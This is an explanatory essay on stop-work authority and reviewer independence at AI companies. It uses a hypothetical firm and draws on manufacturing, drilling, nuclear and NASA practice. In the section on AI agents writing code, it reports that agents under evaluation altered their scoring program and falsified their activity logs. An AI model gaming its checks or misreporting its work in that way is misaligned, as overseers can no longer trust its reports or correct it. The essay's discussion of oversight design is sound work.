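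The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one because the people who can undo a stop often belong to the team that wanted to proceed. Joan may be able to halt the launch on her own authority, but if the manager who promised the release date can grant an exception an hour later, she can only delay the launch by an hour and put her objection on record.

### Toyota's line-stop cord

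The best-known example of workers having the power to stop work is on Toyota's assembly lines, where a worker who notices an abnormality can pull a cord. This is part of what Toyota calls jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". Jidoka also covers machines, which stop themselves when they detect an abnormality.

Pulling the cord gives the supervisor and the worker time to solve the problem before the line stops. A Toyota booklet from 1992, quoted at length in Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), describes the sequence. The pull lights a numbered lamp on a large board, called an andon, and the supervisor hurries to the workstation with that number. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at which every worker has finished one complete job, and stops there if the problem has not been solved.

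Accounts of the cord often leave out the delay between pulling it and the line stopping. When a reader asked whether the cord stops the line or only raises an alert, Toyota UK's *Andon* answered that both descriptions were essentially correct. The delay gives the supervisor time to help, and if the line does stop, no job is left half done. It also makes pulling the cord a much smaller decision, because a worker who is unsure can call for help without necessarily stopping the line.

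Schifferes reported in *The triumph of lean production* (BBC News, 2007) that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers at Ford. The comparison is rough because the plants made different vehicles, but that can hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

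According to Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created a team leader role so that someone would be free to respond. Workers still hardly used the cord, even though Ford had copied the equipment and much of the organisation.

Mark Graban, who writes Lean Blog, explains this by comparing the immediate consequences for the worker. When a worker pulls the cord, the board shows everyone their station number and a supervisor walks over. If the worker stays silent, nothing happens to them that day, and the defect turns up later, somewhere else, without being traced to anyone. Graban argues that the supervisor's reaction changes this calculation, especially when the worker was wrong to pull the cord, and wrong again the next time. This is a consultant's argument, not a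 measurement, but it fits the figures from Georgetown and Dearborn.

Some of Toyota's method would transfer to an AI company. If Joan's first failed attempts automatically brought Pavel and Imran to her desk, she would not have to decide alone whether the problem was serious enough to threaten the launch. The fixed position would transfer less well. A supervisor can often refit a seatbelt before the car reaches the end of the station, but Pavel needed three days to retrain his filter, so many alerts at Tarnbrook would become real stops.

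### Offshore drilling: everyone can stop, one person restarts

US offshore drilling has the clearest legal version of stop authority. In April 2013, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement added it to the safety rules for oil and gas operations in federal waters through *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. The rules create two powers, stop work authority and ultimate work authority. The current text is on the eCFR site, in Title 30, sections 250.1930 and 250.1931.

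Everyone on the facility has stop work authority. The operator's procedures must give anyone who sees an imminent danger the power and the duty to halt the job or refuse a task "without fear of reprisal". The rule defines such a danger as a condition, activity or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must then make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, because abandoning a well partway through an operation can also be dangerous.

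The operator must identify in advance the one person who holds ultimate work authority, and everyone must know who that is at all times, including when the role changes hands. If several facilities are attached or working close together, one person must hold the authority over all of them. Work may resume when this person determines that the imminent danger does not exist or has passed, and someone must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable.

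Stopping the drilling is deliberately easier than restarting it. A cook or a contractor can halt it without proving anything to a superior, but cannot keep it halted. The person with ultimate work authority can restart it, but must make a specific written finding about the danger. A belief that the project is behind schedule is not a ground for restarting.

The rules also require operators to explain stop work authority to all new personnel, include it in the safety analysis for each job, and review it at safety meetings. Operators must keep records of the training and reviews for two years. But these sections do not require a record of each stop, so an operator could comply with them without knowing how often its workers stop work.

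The regulation does not require the person with ultimate work authority to be independent of the people who profit from drilling. The American steelworkers' union (USW) proposes a stricter condition for restarting work. Its *Stop Work Authority* (2022) argues that a stop should last until workers, the union and management are all satisfied that someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it. That gives the person who stopped the work a say in when it resumes, but makes the dispute longer if the parties disagree.

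Tarnbrook could not copy the offshore rule unchanged, because that rule applies to imminent danger, and a failed test five days before a launch is not an imminent danger in the ordinary sense. Any harm would come weeks or months after the release, and only if a malicious user succeeded, so the manager could correctly tell Joan that nobody would be hurt today. An AI company needs a trigger based on evidence about the model, such as a result outside a documented limit or the discovery that a safeguard is not running.

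*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) adapts the idea to AI training, in a proposal for a hypothetical project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated contact would carry out the order, and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would require approval from increasingly senior people. The employee might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board within several more hours.

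If staff can pause the work themselves, a saboteur or a nervous employee could keep interrupting it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause instead, but notes that nobody knows how quickly a dangerous situation might develop. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits the damage any one person can do.

On Tarnbrook's figures, a company can probably afford false alarms of this kind. Each hour-long pause costs at most $40,000, so ten in a sixty-day run would add up to at most $400,000, or 1.4% of the run's total cost. A company could accept that in exchange for catching one serious problem early. A false alarm would be much harder to justify for a public launch, where it can break a contract.

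### The car industry's power to stop shipment

IATF 16949, the quality standard that suppliers to carmakers work under, adds requirements to ISO 9001 and gives the power to a narrower group. According to 16949 Store's *Leadership's Responsibilities in the 16949 2016 Quality Management System*, clause 5.3.2 gives staff responsible for conformity to product requirements the authority to stop shipment, and production if necessary, to correct quality problems. *Matrice des chapitres comparés ISO/TS 16949 vs IATF 16949*, a comparison with the previous standard by the certification company DEKRA, lists the clause as expanded and summarises its subject as "Authority to stop delivery".

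The clause also requires people with this responsibility on every shift, so a factory that runs all night cannot comply by giving it only to a quality director who works days.

This approach suits a software company better than the offshore one in some respects. A product that fails its requirements is enough reason to stop work, even without imminent danger. Shipment and production are also separate, so Joan could keep the model from customers while Pavel went on working on it. The approach gives the authority to stop work to the people already responsible for conformity, whereas the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 does not expressly give it to testers. Its weakness is that a company can define the responsible group as narrowly as it likes. If Tarnbrook decided that only Imran was responsible for conformity, Joan would still have no power to stop anything.

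### Do workers use the power?

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, studied workers' ability to stop work in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, where many employers give workers a written "Authority to Stop an Unsafe Task". They asked ten focus groups of workers in various roles what helped and what hindered them in stopping work. They found that stopping depended on procedures, technical conditions and the people around the worker, as well as the worker's own willingness. They concluded that a written authority needs a supportive environment to be effective.

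A later paper gives more detail on the obstacles. Workers in the focus groups feared how others would respond, disagreed about whether a situation was dangerous, and worried about their credibility. Experience and job security also mattered. Written policies helped because workers could cite the policy, rather than their personal judgement, as the reason for stopping. Support from managers and teammates also helped.

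This study is limited because people in a focus group describe what they remember, and they tend to remember the dramatic cases. David Provan, a co-author, acknowledged in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team never observed a decision to stop as it happened.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), a researcher spent three months inside a water utility and went out with six maintenance crews, ten operators in all. The crews stopped work often, with at least one stop on more than half of the observed days. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. New employees discussed when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

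The operators had ordinary reasons, such as a shift that was about to end, a repair that would cut off customers' water at dinner time, or a job that would be easier with a bigger crew or different tools. Many of these decisions made the work safer, though the operators did not think of them as safety decisions. They also did not have to justify them to the dispatchers, who believed what the operators said the job needed.

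Formal procedures had much less effect. The researcher saw a checklist requirement lead a crew to stop only once, when a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and needed a railway observer. All but one of the crews said at least one of that day's checklists contained items they could not comply with. They carried on because the next crew would have faced the same problem. Crews also hesitated to stop when the job was urgent and no replacement crew was available.

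Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should rely less on policies and assertiveness training, and instead give workers another way to get the job done that they can arrange themselves. But they defined a stop broadly enough to include any job that a crew did not finish at the assigned time with the usual people, even if the crew had run out of hours. Handing a leaking pipe to a larger crew is a much easier decision than halting a product launch in front of the chief executive, and Havinga accepted on the podcast that difficult decisions to stop probably exist too.

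The two studies are compatible because people find it easy to stop work when stopping is a normal step towards finishing the job and somebody else can take over, but difficult when it looks like a refusal. *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, a student thesis (Greenshields, 2017), agrees with Weber's focus groups. It found that formal schemes in practice often differ from what organisations advocate, but it rests on only six interviews in western Canada, so it adds little evidence.

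The water utility's example suggests that Tarnbrook should prepare an alternative in advance. If the company has already arranged to offer the model to only fifty vetted customers when a safeguard fails, Joan can propose that instead of stopping the launch, and her manager will still have something to show customers on the promised date.

### What AI practitioners report

Studies of AI companies have mostly examined ethics, not stopping work specifically, but they describe how much power staff believe they have. Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI. They found that companies typically reacted to outside pressure, such as bad press, and that few people had responsible AI work in their formal job description. Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. They found that even relatively powerful engineers often could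 not resolve the concerns they raised, and that job insecurity and company incentives held them back.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources and trying to show that ethical improvements also improved quality. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and those who raised problems did so at personal risk.

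In both of the 2023 studies, staff saw the product manager as the person to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, mostly at technology companies in the United States, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. The product managers saw themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by more senior leaders, not as gatekeepers who could decide whether a product shipped. Some assumed that another team had already checked whether the product was responsible.

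This means an engineer can expect a decision that nobody makes. At Tarnbrook, Joan might take her result to the product manager, believing that person can delay the launch, while the product manager assumes that Joan's department would have stopped it if the problem were serious.

Incentives make the gap worse. One interviewee said "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility means. Smith and colleagues say that delaying a shipment needs organisational incentives, while individuals often take smaller steps, such as protecting private data, on their own initiative.

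Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of carrying out adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail. The paper incorrectly describes them as 14 times as likely to do it. If 5% of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14 would mean that about 42% of those with one did, which is roughly eight and a half times the rate. The survey does not show that the policy caused the testing, since a careful company may be more likely to have both. Only half the respondents called themselves product managers, and many worked in manufacturing, retail or other industries that mainly use AI rather than develop it, so the results may not hold for a frontier developer.

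None of these studies counted how often an engineer or tester halted a training run or a release, though the companies could supply the figures. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI developer publish how many decisions people challenged, how many changed as a result, and how many were stopped. They argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and would rather a company admit it has never stopped anything than describe its process.

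They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops could mean either that staff are vigilant or that the work reaching them is poor. They think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop the work.

A company that has never had a real stop can hold a drill. One evening Tarnbrook could ask Joan to halt a practice copy of the service, without telling the engineer on duty beforehand, and time how long it takes. If she can't find the right telephone number, or the engineer refuses to act without the manager's consent, the company will find out without disrupting the service for customers.

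### When AI agents write and review the code

All of these arrangements depend on a person being able to look at the work before it goes ahead. AI agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, make this harder because they produce code much faster than people can read it.

If a careful review takes 20 minutes and an engineer can spend six hours a day on reviews, one engineer can review 18 changes a day and two can review 36. This was enough when Tarnbrook's staff wrote 30 changes a day. If agents now submit 600 a day, the two engineers have 72 seconds for each change. They can still approve every change, but not with enough time to judge whether they should. Reviewing all 600 carefully would take 34 engineers.

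The two engineers cannot review every change, so Tarnbrook could require human sign-off only for changes that affect safeguards, monitoring, access permissions or the stop mechanisms. If these make up 4% of changes, or 24 a day, the engineers can review them properly and have time for 12 others chosen at random. The random sample will not catch most faults. If 1% of the remaining changes contain a serious fault, 12 reviews have an 11% chance of finding one on a given day. Over 20 working days the chance is 91%, so the company would probably discover a general problem within a month, but many faulty changes would already have gone through.

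Another AI system can review the rest, but its approval is not a sign-off, because nobody in a named role would answer for it. Software can record that a model approved a change, but the model cannot explain the decision to a board a year later or be dismissed over it. Under the October draft of EN 18286, a provider could let an AI reviewer approve routine changes, but a person would have to approve the risk control measures.

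A reviewing agent that is a copy of the model that wrote the code may also have the same blind spots, much as Pavel would if he tested his own filter. And a company should not rely on an agent's own account of what it did. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, in 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that a separate system always write the record.

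An AI reviewer's refusal can safely carry more weight than its approval, because a mistaken refusal only delays a sound change, while a mistaken approval lets a dangerous one through if nobody else checks it. Tarnbrook could let the AI reviewer block any change until a person lifts the block, but treat its approval only as evidence for the human reviewer. This would add to the human reviewers' work. If the AI reviewer blocked 5% of 600 daily changes, it would send 30 a day to two engineers who are already fully occupied, so Tarnbrook would need two more.

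Someone can still be accountable for letting agents make changes that no person reads. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. They propose a register in which each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, and only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

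The expiry date helps because the agent then stops, rather than continues, if nobody acts. Suppose Pavel sets up an agent to update his filter every week, and then moves to another team. Without an expiry date, the agent will keep changing a safety measure that nobody is watching. An expiry date of, say, 90 days stops the agent, and someone at Tarnbrook has to decide whether to take it over.

Developers' statements about this in 2026 were mostly about how models should behave. In September, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models to resist shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but point out that it leaves open which person can shut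 it down and who is accountable if that person fails to do so. OpenAI's September guidelines for training go somewhat further, because under them a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

The same paper asks developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. It warns of "review debt", which builds up when a company starts the next model before it has dealt with important questions about the last one. It does not treat any particular ratio of the two times as dangerous, because the length of a check does not determine its quality.

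A company could apply that idea to its daily work. If Tarnbrook's agents doubled their output, they would submit 48 safety-related changes a day, but the two engineers could review only 36, even if they abandoned the random sample. The backlog would grow by 12 a day. At first this would only delay the changes, because none can proceed without sign-off. But someone will soon ask the engineers to keep up, and they could do so only by cutting each review from 20 minutes to 15, and then to less.

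Tarnbrook could instead make the agents wait. If the company set a limit of 72 unreviewed changes, which is two days' work for the reviewers, the agents would have to stop submitting safety-related changes on the sixth day. The engineers would not need to confront anyone, and a manager who wanted faster work would have to hire another reviewer or sign an order raising the limit.

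## What makes a reviewer independent enough to say no?

Tarnbrook can write rules that let Joan halt a release and Imran refuse a filter, but both work for people who want the launch to go ahead. If Imran refuses, Helen could cut his budget, pass him over for promotion or replace him. Whether he refuses anyway depends partly on his character, which the company cannot check in advance, though it can check how much his job exposes him to this kind of retaliation.

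Independence has five parts, and each leaves evidence in contracts, budgets, access records or board minutes. Suppose Tarnbrook looks at Imran's position and finds this:

| Part | What to check | Imran's position |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, pay and removal | Who appoints the reviewer, sets the pay and can end the job | Helen does all three |
| Budget and deadline | Who pays for the tests and decides when the answer is due | Helen sets the budget; the manager who promised the launch date schedules Joan's tests |
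| Access | Whether the reviewer can see the evidence and question staff without asking permission | He receives Joan's full report but needs the manager's consent to run tests of his own |
| Route to the board | Whether the reviewer can speak to directors without the chief executive | He meets the board only when Helen invites him |
| Gain from a launch | Whether a bonus, shares or promotion depend on the release | He holds shares in Tarnbrook |

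One weak part can make the others ineffective. Imran gains little from a private meeting with the board if Helen can dismiss him the next day, or from a secure job if nobody shows him the attempts that got past the filter. Tarnbrook should therefore first fix the part that a manager could most easily use to change Imran's answer.

The leading developers also protect reviewers' independence unevenly. For example, Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly, but its policy does not specify who can dismiss the Responsible Scaling Officer.

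### The three lines model

Many large companies use the three lines model, and the EU Code of Practice divides responsibilities in a similar way. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' version of the model, the staff who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks, while risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

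*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill these roles at an AI company. Research leads would own the risks of their projects, and the chief technology or chief scientific officer would own the risks of research and products as a whole. A chief risk officer would lead the people who challenge them. At Tarnbrook, Pavel and his manager own the risk. Joan also counts as an owner because she reports to the same manager, although her job is to find fault with Pavel's work. Imran is a challenger, and Tarnbrook has no internal auditor.

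Under the model, the challengers and auditors provide independent advice and information but have no veto. Giving them one blurs the roles. Schuett places a legal team among the challengers only if it has no power to decide, and among the owners if it is responsible for compliance. By that reasoning, Imran becomes more like an owner each time he approves a filter, because he then shares responsibility for the result. Somebody else therefore has to check how he uses his veto, though this does not make the veto a mistake.

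Companies adopted the model widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited business units with unaudited ones, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, though the actual risk may not have fallen.

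Critics of the model point to its record in banking. The owners of a risk often earned more by taking it, and the people meant to challenge them worked close enough to them to pick up their attitudes. These challengers also saw only what the owners chose to show them, and often lacked the skill to dispute it. Critics also say that several layers of checking let each group assume another has caught the problem. Schuett accepts that these weaknesses are real but argues that much of the outcome depends on how a company sets up the model.

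### What internal audit would add

In corporate governance, internal audit means a permanent team that evaluates risk management and reports directly to the board, rather than any check a company carries out on itself. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that developers need such a team because directors depend on executives for their information. Most directors work part-time, and executives may tell them what they want to hear.

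The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that figure. If Imran reported that 0.3% of attacks get past the filter, an auditor would examine whether Joan's attempts resembled real attacks and whether anyone had left out awkward results. The auditor would also check whether Tarnbrook follows its own safety framework. Schuett points out that a pause is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude their safeguards are adequate. To check whether this has happened, auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read the documents behind a decision.

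At the time, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had such a team, although large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had general internal audit departments. The EU Code of Practice has since suggested a head of internal audit as one way to give the board assurance.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to staff an internal audit team. Employees know the systems and can work without sending secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it needs access to sensitive material and may want to sell the company other services. The third option is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, and Gomez and colleagues consider this the most flexible.

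METR reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This approach protects secrets, but it makes the reviewer depend on the company to give complete and honest answers.

Auditors also need to examine more than the organisation chart. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures, but its staff had left a known software flaw unrepaired. An audit of who reports to whom would have missed that. Gomez and colleagues therefore distinguish audits of the model, of surrounding systems such as monitoring and access controls, and of the governance of release decisions.

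An internal audit team can lose its independence too. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Internal audit standards protect the head of audit by requiring the board to approve that person's appointment and removal. Tarnbrook could apply the same rule to Imran without creating an audit team.

### What experts wanted and what developers have promised

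Experts supported these arrangements early. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 people in April and May 2023 what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of them staff at such companies. Respondents rated 50 practices, though some skipped the optional questions.

| Practice | Agreed somewhat or strongly | Number who answered |
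|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of governance | 86.5% | 37 |
| Internal audit team, independent of senior management | 86.3% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 81.1% | 37 |
| Chief risk officer | 78.9% | 38 |

These figures are less impressive when compared with the rest of the survey, where agreement averaged 85.2%. Internal audit ranked 36th of the 50 practices by strength of support. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff gave it an average of 1.12 and other respondents 1.55, though Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single practice. They chose whom to invite, so the results do not represent AI experts in general. The survey is mainly useful as evidence that many people inside these companies endorsed independent checks in 2023.

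In late 2025, AI developers' published promises on risk governance still fell short of practice in other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic scored highest at 49%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi company, at 38% and OpenAI at 35%. Google DeepMind scored 11%, and Cohere scored lowest at 7%.

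Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored zero on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% on the latter for its Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer makes the decisions or challenges them. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company that combined the best governance provisions of all twelve would have scored 75%, so developers could improve a lot by copying one another.

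These scores measure what a company has written in its framework. Alphabet has an internal audit department, for instance, but its AI subsidiary gets no credit for it because the subsidiary's framework doesn't mention one. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

The newest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

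Those grades are an imperfect guide to whether a reviewer could refuse a release, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing. The reviewers' comments on safety frameworks are more relevant. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and Meta for giving its board no power over deployment. They found no advisory, audit or oversight body in xAI's framework. The Future of Life Institute also said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The two ratings rely on different evidence and differ in the details, but both indicate that independent oversight is weak across the industry.

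### Nuclear power: freedom from cost and schedule

Older industries have made reviewers independent in different ways. US rules for nuclear power plants focus on pressure from cost and schedule. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations, like the rule for spent-fuel storage, requires quality-assurance staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", as NRC slides quote it. The regulations site CustomsMobile still carried this text in August 2026.

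Appendix B also requires different degrees of independence for different tasks. The person who checks a design must not be its original designer, but may come from the same organisation. A colleague of Pavel's could therefore check the design of his filter, but Pavel could not. An inspector must not have done the work under inspection, and an auditor must have no direct responsibility for the area under audit.

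The rule does not cover other parts of independence, such as the reviewer's pay, shares or protection from dismissal, and a company and its regulator can disagree about how much independence is "sufficient". The rule works partly because the regulator can inspect the plant and take enforcement action. Copying the sentence into its own policy would not give a frontier developer a regulator with those powers.

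### NASA: separate money and control of the requirements

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators found that the safety staff relied on the shuttle programme for resources while reviewing its work. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs.

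This authority would set the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. Warwick, reporting for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The equivalent at Tarnbrook would be to give Imran control of the 1% limit, so that neither the product manager nor Helen could raise it to 10% in the week of a launch.

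The board also called for an independent safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to a summary of its findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Without that authority, a safety officer at headquarters can be free to speak while the inspectors who supply the facts still answer to the programme. Tarnbrook has this problem because Joan's manager could shorten her tests before Imran sees a result.

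Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, argued that good managers are not enough. When a dispute arose later in 2003 over whether NASA should have sent a crew to the International Space Station, he told a committee of Congress that "the system did not take care of this problem itself", as SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reported. He did not want safety to depend on managers stepping in a year or so later, when cost and schedule pressures had returned.

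NASA's current rules are less strict than the board's proposal, because a manager and the technical authority share the decision to accept a risk. But the authority's funding is still separate from the project's. NASA also created an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests and analyses, according to NASA's 2004 plan for applying the lessons of Columbia to the space station programme. Reviewers who can run their own tests can check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

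### IEC 61508: more distance for greater harm

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant. It increases the assessor's independence with the harm that a failure could cause:

| Possible consequence | Least independent assessor allowed |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | A person who did not do the work and is not responsible for it |
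| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Such a person, or a separate department in harder cases |
| Several deaths | A separate department, or a separate organisation in harder cases |
| Very many deaths | A separate organisation |

A case is harder if the design is complex, the technology is new or the company has little experience with similar designs. Another scale in the standard depends on how reliable the safety system must be. The assessors must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information, and they then recommend acceptance, acceptance with conditions or rejection.

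On this scale, a colleague from another team could assess a change to Tarnbrook's chat window, but a separate organisation would have to assess the pathogen filter, because a failure could contribute to very many deaths. Few frontier developers could claim the middle rows' exemption for familiar technology. Under the standard, a skilled internal group can count as a separate organisation if its management and resources are separate from those of the developers.

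The grading avoids spending the same effort on every decision, but it measures only how far the reviewer is from the work. An outside assessor may still depend on the developer for fees. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised this problem about external tests at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because the developers offered to pay the testers. Tarnbrook could reduce the pressure by having a board member choose the assessor and by paying a fixed fee before the result is known.

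### Does distance cost too much?

The main objection to independent review is that the people furthest from a model understand it least. Imran already knows less about the filter than Pavel does, and someone from another company would know even less. An ignorant reviewer can miss a serious fault that Pavel's colleagues would have noticed, or block a safe release over a misunderstanding. Either way, engineers soon start to treat the review as an obstacle.

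Independent review also takes time. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks and that major models come out about every 110 days, so an audit would take up 38% to 51% of the time between releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit that found flaws in the methods could have added weeks or months. But he argues that delay can also protect a company. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023. Most of the harm from a pathogen, however, would fall on people outside the company.

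The objection is strong against sending every release to a distant auditor, but much weaker against changing whom a nearby reviewer answers to. Joan can keep her desk beside Pavel's, read his code and attend his team's meetings while Imran sets her pay, appraises her work and approves her test schedule. Imran can report to a board member. Nobody loses any knowledge of the filter, and the launch takes longer only if someone finds a problem. NASA uses a version of this arrangement, in which technical authorities work alongside a project but have a separate chain of command.

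A reviewer with a separate reporting line can still feel pressure to approve. Joan eats lunch with Pavel's team and knows how a refusal would hurt them. At banks, some challengers adopted the attitudes of the people they were supposed to challenge, which suggests that such closeness can weaken a reviewer's independence. Tarnbrook could move reviewers to a different product every year or two, but each time it would give up some of the knowledge that made the reviewer useful.

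The organisation could also ask someone further from the work to examine a few past approvals each year. Because these reviews would not hold up any launch, that person could take six weeks over a single file. Internal auditors' professional standards add a safeguard for people who change jobs, presuming a conflict if an auditor reviews work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If Pavel joined Imran's team, he should not judge his own filter the following month.

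No study has compared embedded and distant reviewers at AI companies. The case for combining them rests on other industries and on timing, since a release decision takes days and an audit takes weeks.

### Shares in the company

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which can give a reviewer a large stake in the launch. Suppose Imran's shares are worth $3 million and his salary is $200,000 a year. If Tarnbrook launches before a rival does, the company's value will rise by 10% and his shares will be worth $3.3 million. If the filter fails badly, the company will collapse and his shares will be worth nothing.

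Financially, Imran gains by approving the filter unless he thinks the chance of collapse is above about 9%, because 91% of $3.3 million is $3 million. With a 2% chance of collapse, his expected gain from approving is $234,000, more than a year's salary. This calculation does not count the people a pathogen might kill, because Imran can lose no more than his shares are worth, however many people die.

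A reviewer who owns shares in the company has some reason for caution, because they have more to lose from a scandal than an employee on a fixed wage. This incentive helps with faults that would mainly hurt customers and sales. It helps least with a small chance of enormous harm to outsiders, the kind of risk that safety frameworks are meant to control.

Share schemes can also make dismissal more costly for a reviewer. Employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the rest if they leave. If Imran has earned only a quarter of his, Helen could take away $2.25 million by dismissing him. Tarnbrook could remove that threat by letting reviewers keep all their shares if they are dismissed without the board's approval.

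The simplest remedy is to pay reviewers in cash, with the amount set by the board and not tied to any launch. If Imran's $3 million covers four years, replacing it would cost $750,000 a year. A well-funded developer can afford this for a few people, but some good candidates will still prefer shares that might increase tenfold in value. The company could let these candidates hold shares but bar them from approving the releases that most affect the share price.

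Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company, but its first decision-makers under the policy include founders, who have one. Neither rating includes pay in its main governance headings, so outsiders have little information on how developers pay the people who approve their safeguards.

### What can a firm of ten do?

A firm of ten people cannot have a separate audit department, and its reviewer may sit next to the founder. If delaying a launch by a month could leave the firm without money and everyone, including the reviewer, without a job, the reviewer is under pressure to approve it no matter who they report to.

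Some parts of independence are still easy to provide in a small firm. The reviewer can see all the code and talk to everyone who wrote it, which is harder in a large company. The founder can agree to a minimum testing period at the start of the project, before anyone has promised a customer a date. An outside director can speak to the reviewer alone once a month, and the firm can require that director's consent before the founder dismisses the reviewer or cuts the reviewer's pay. If the founder is the only director, an investor or an experienced adviser could take on this role by contract, though an investor may want the launch as much as the founder does.

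These steps would give the firm roughly what IEC 61508 calls an independent person, which is enough for minor harms. For more serious harms, the firm should hire an outside specialist. A specialist with many clients can more easily refuse approval and risk losing one of them. Five days' work at an assumed $2,000 a day would cost $10,000, and the specialist could concentrate on the one or two safeguards whose failure would hurt the most people.

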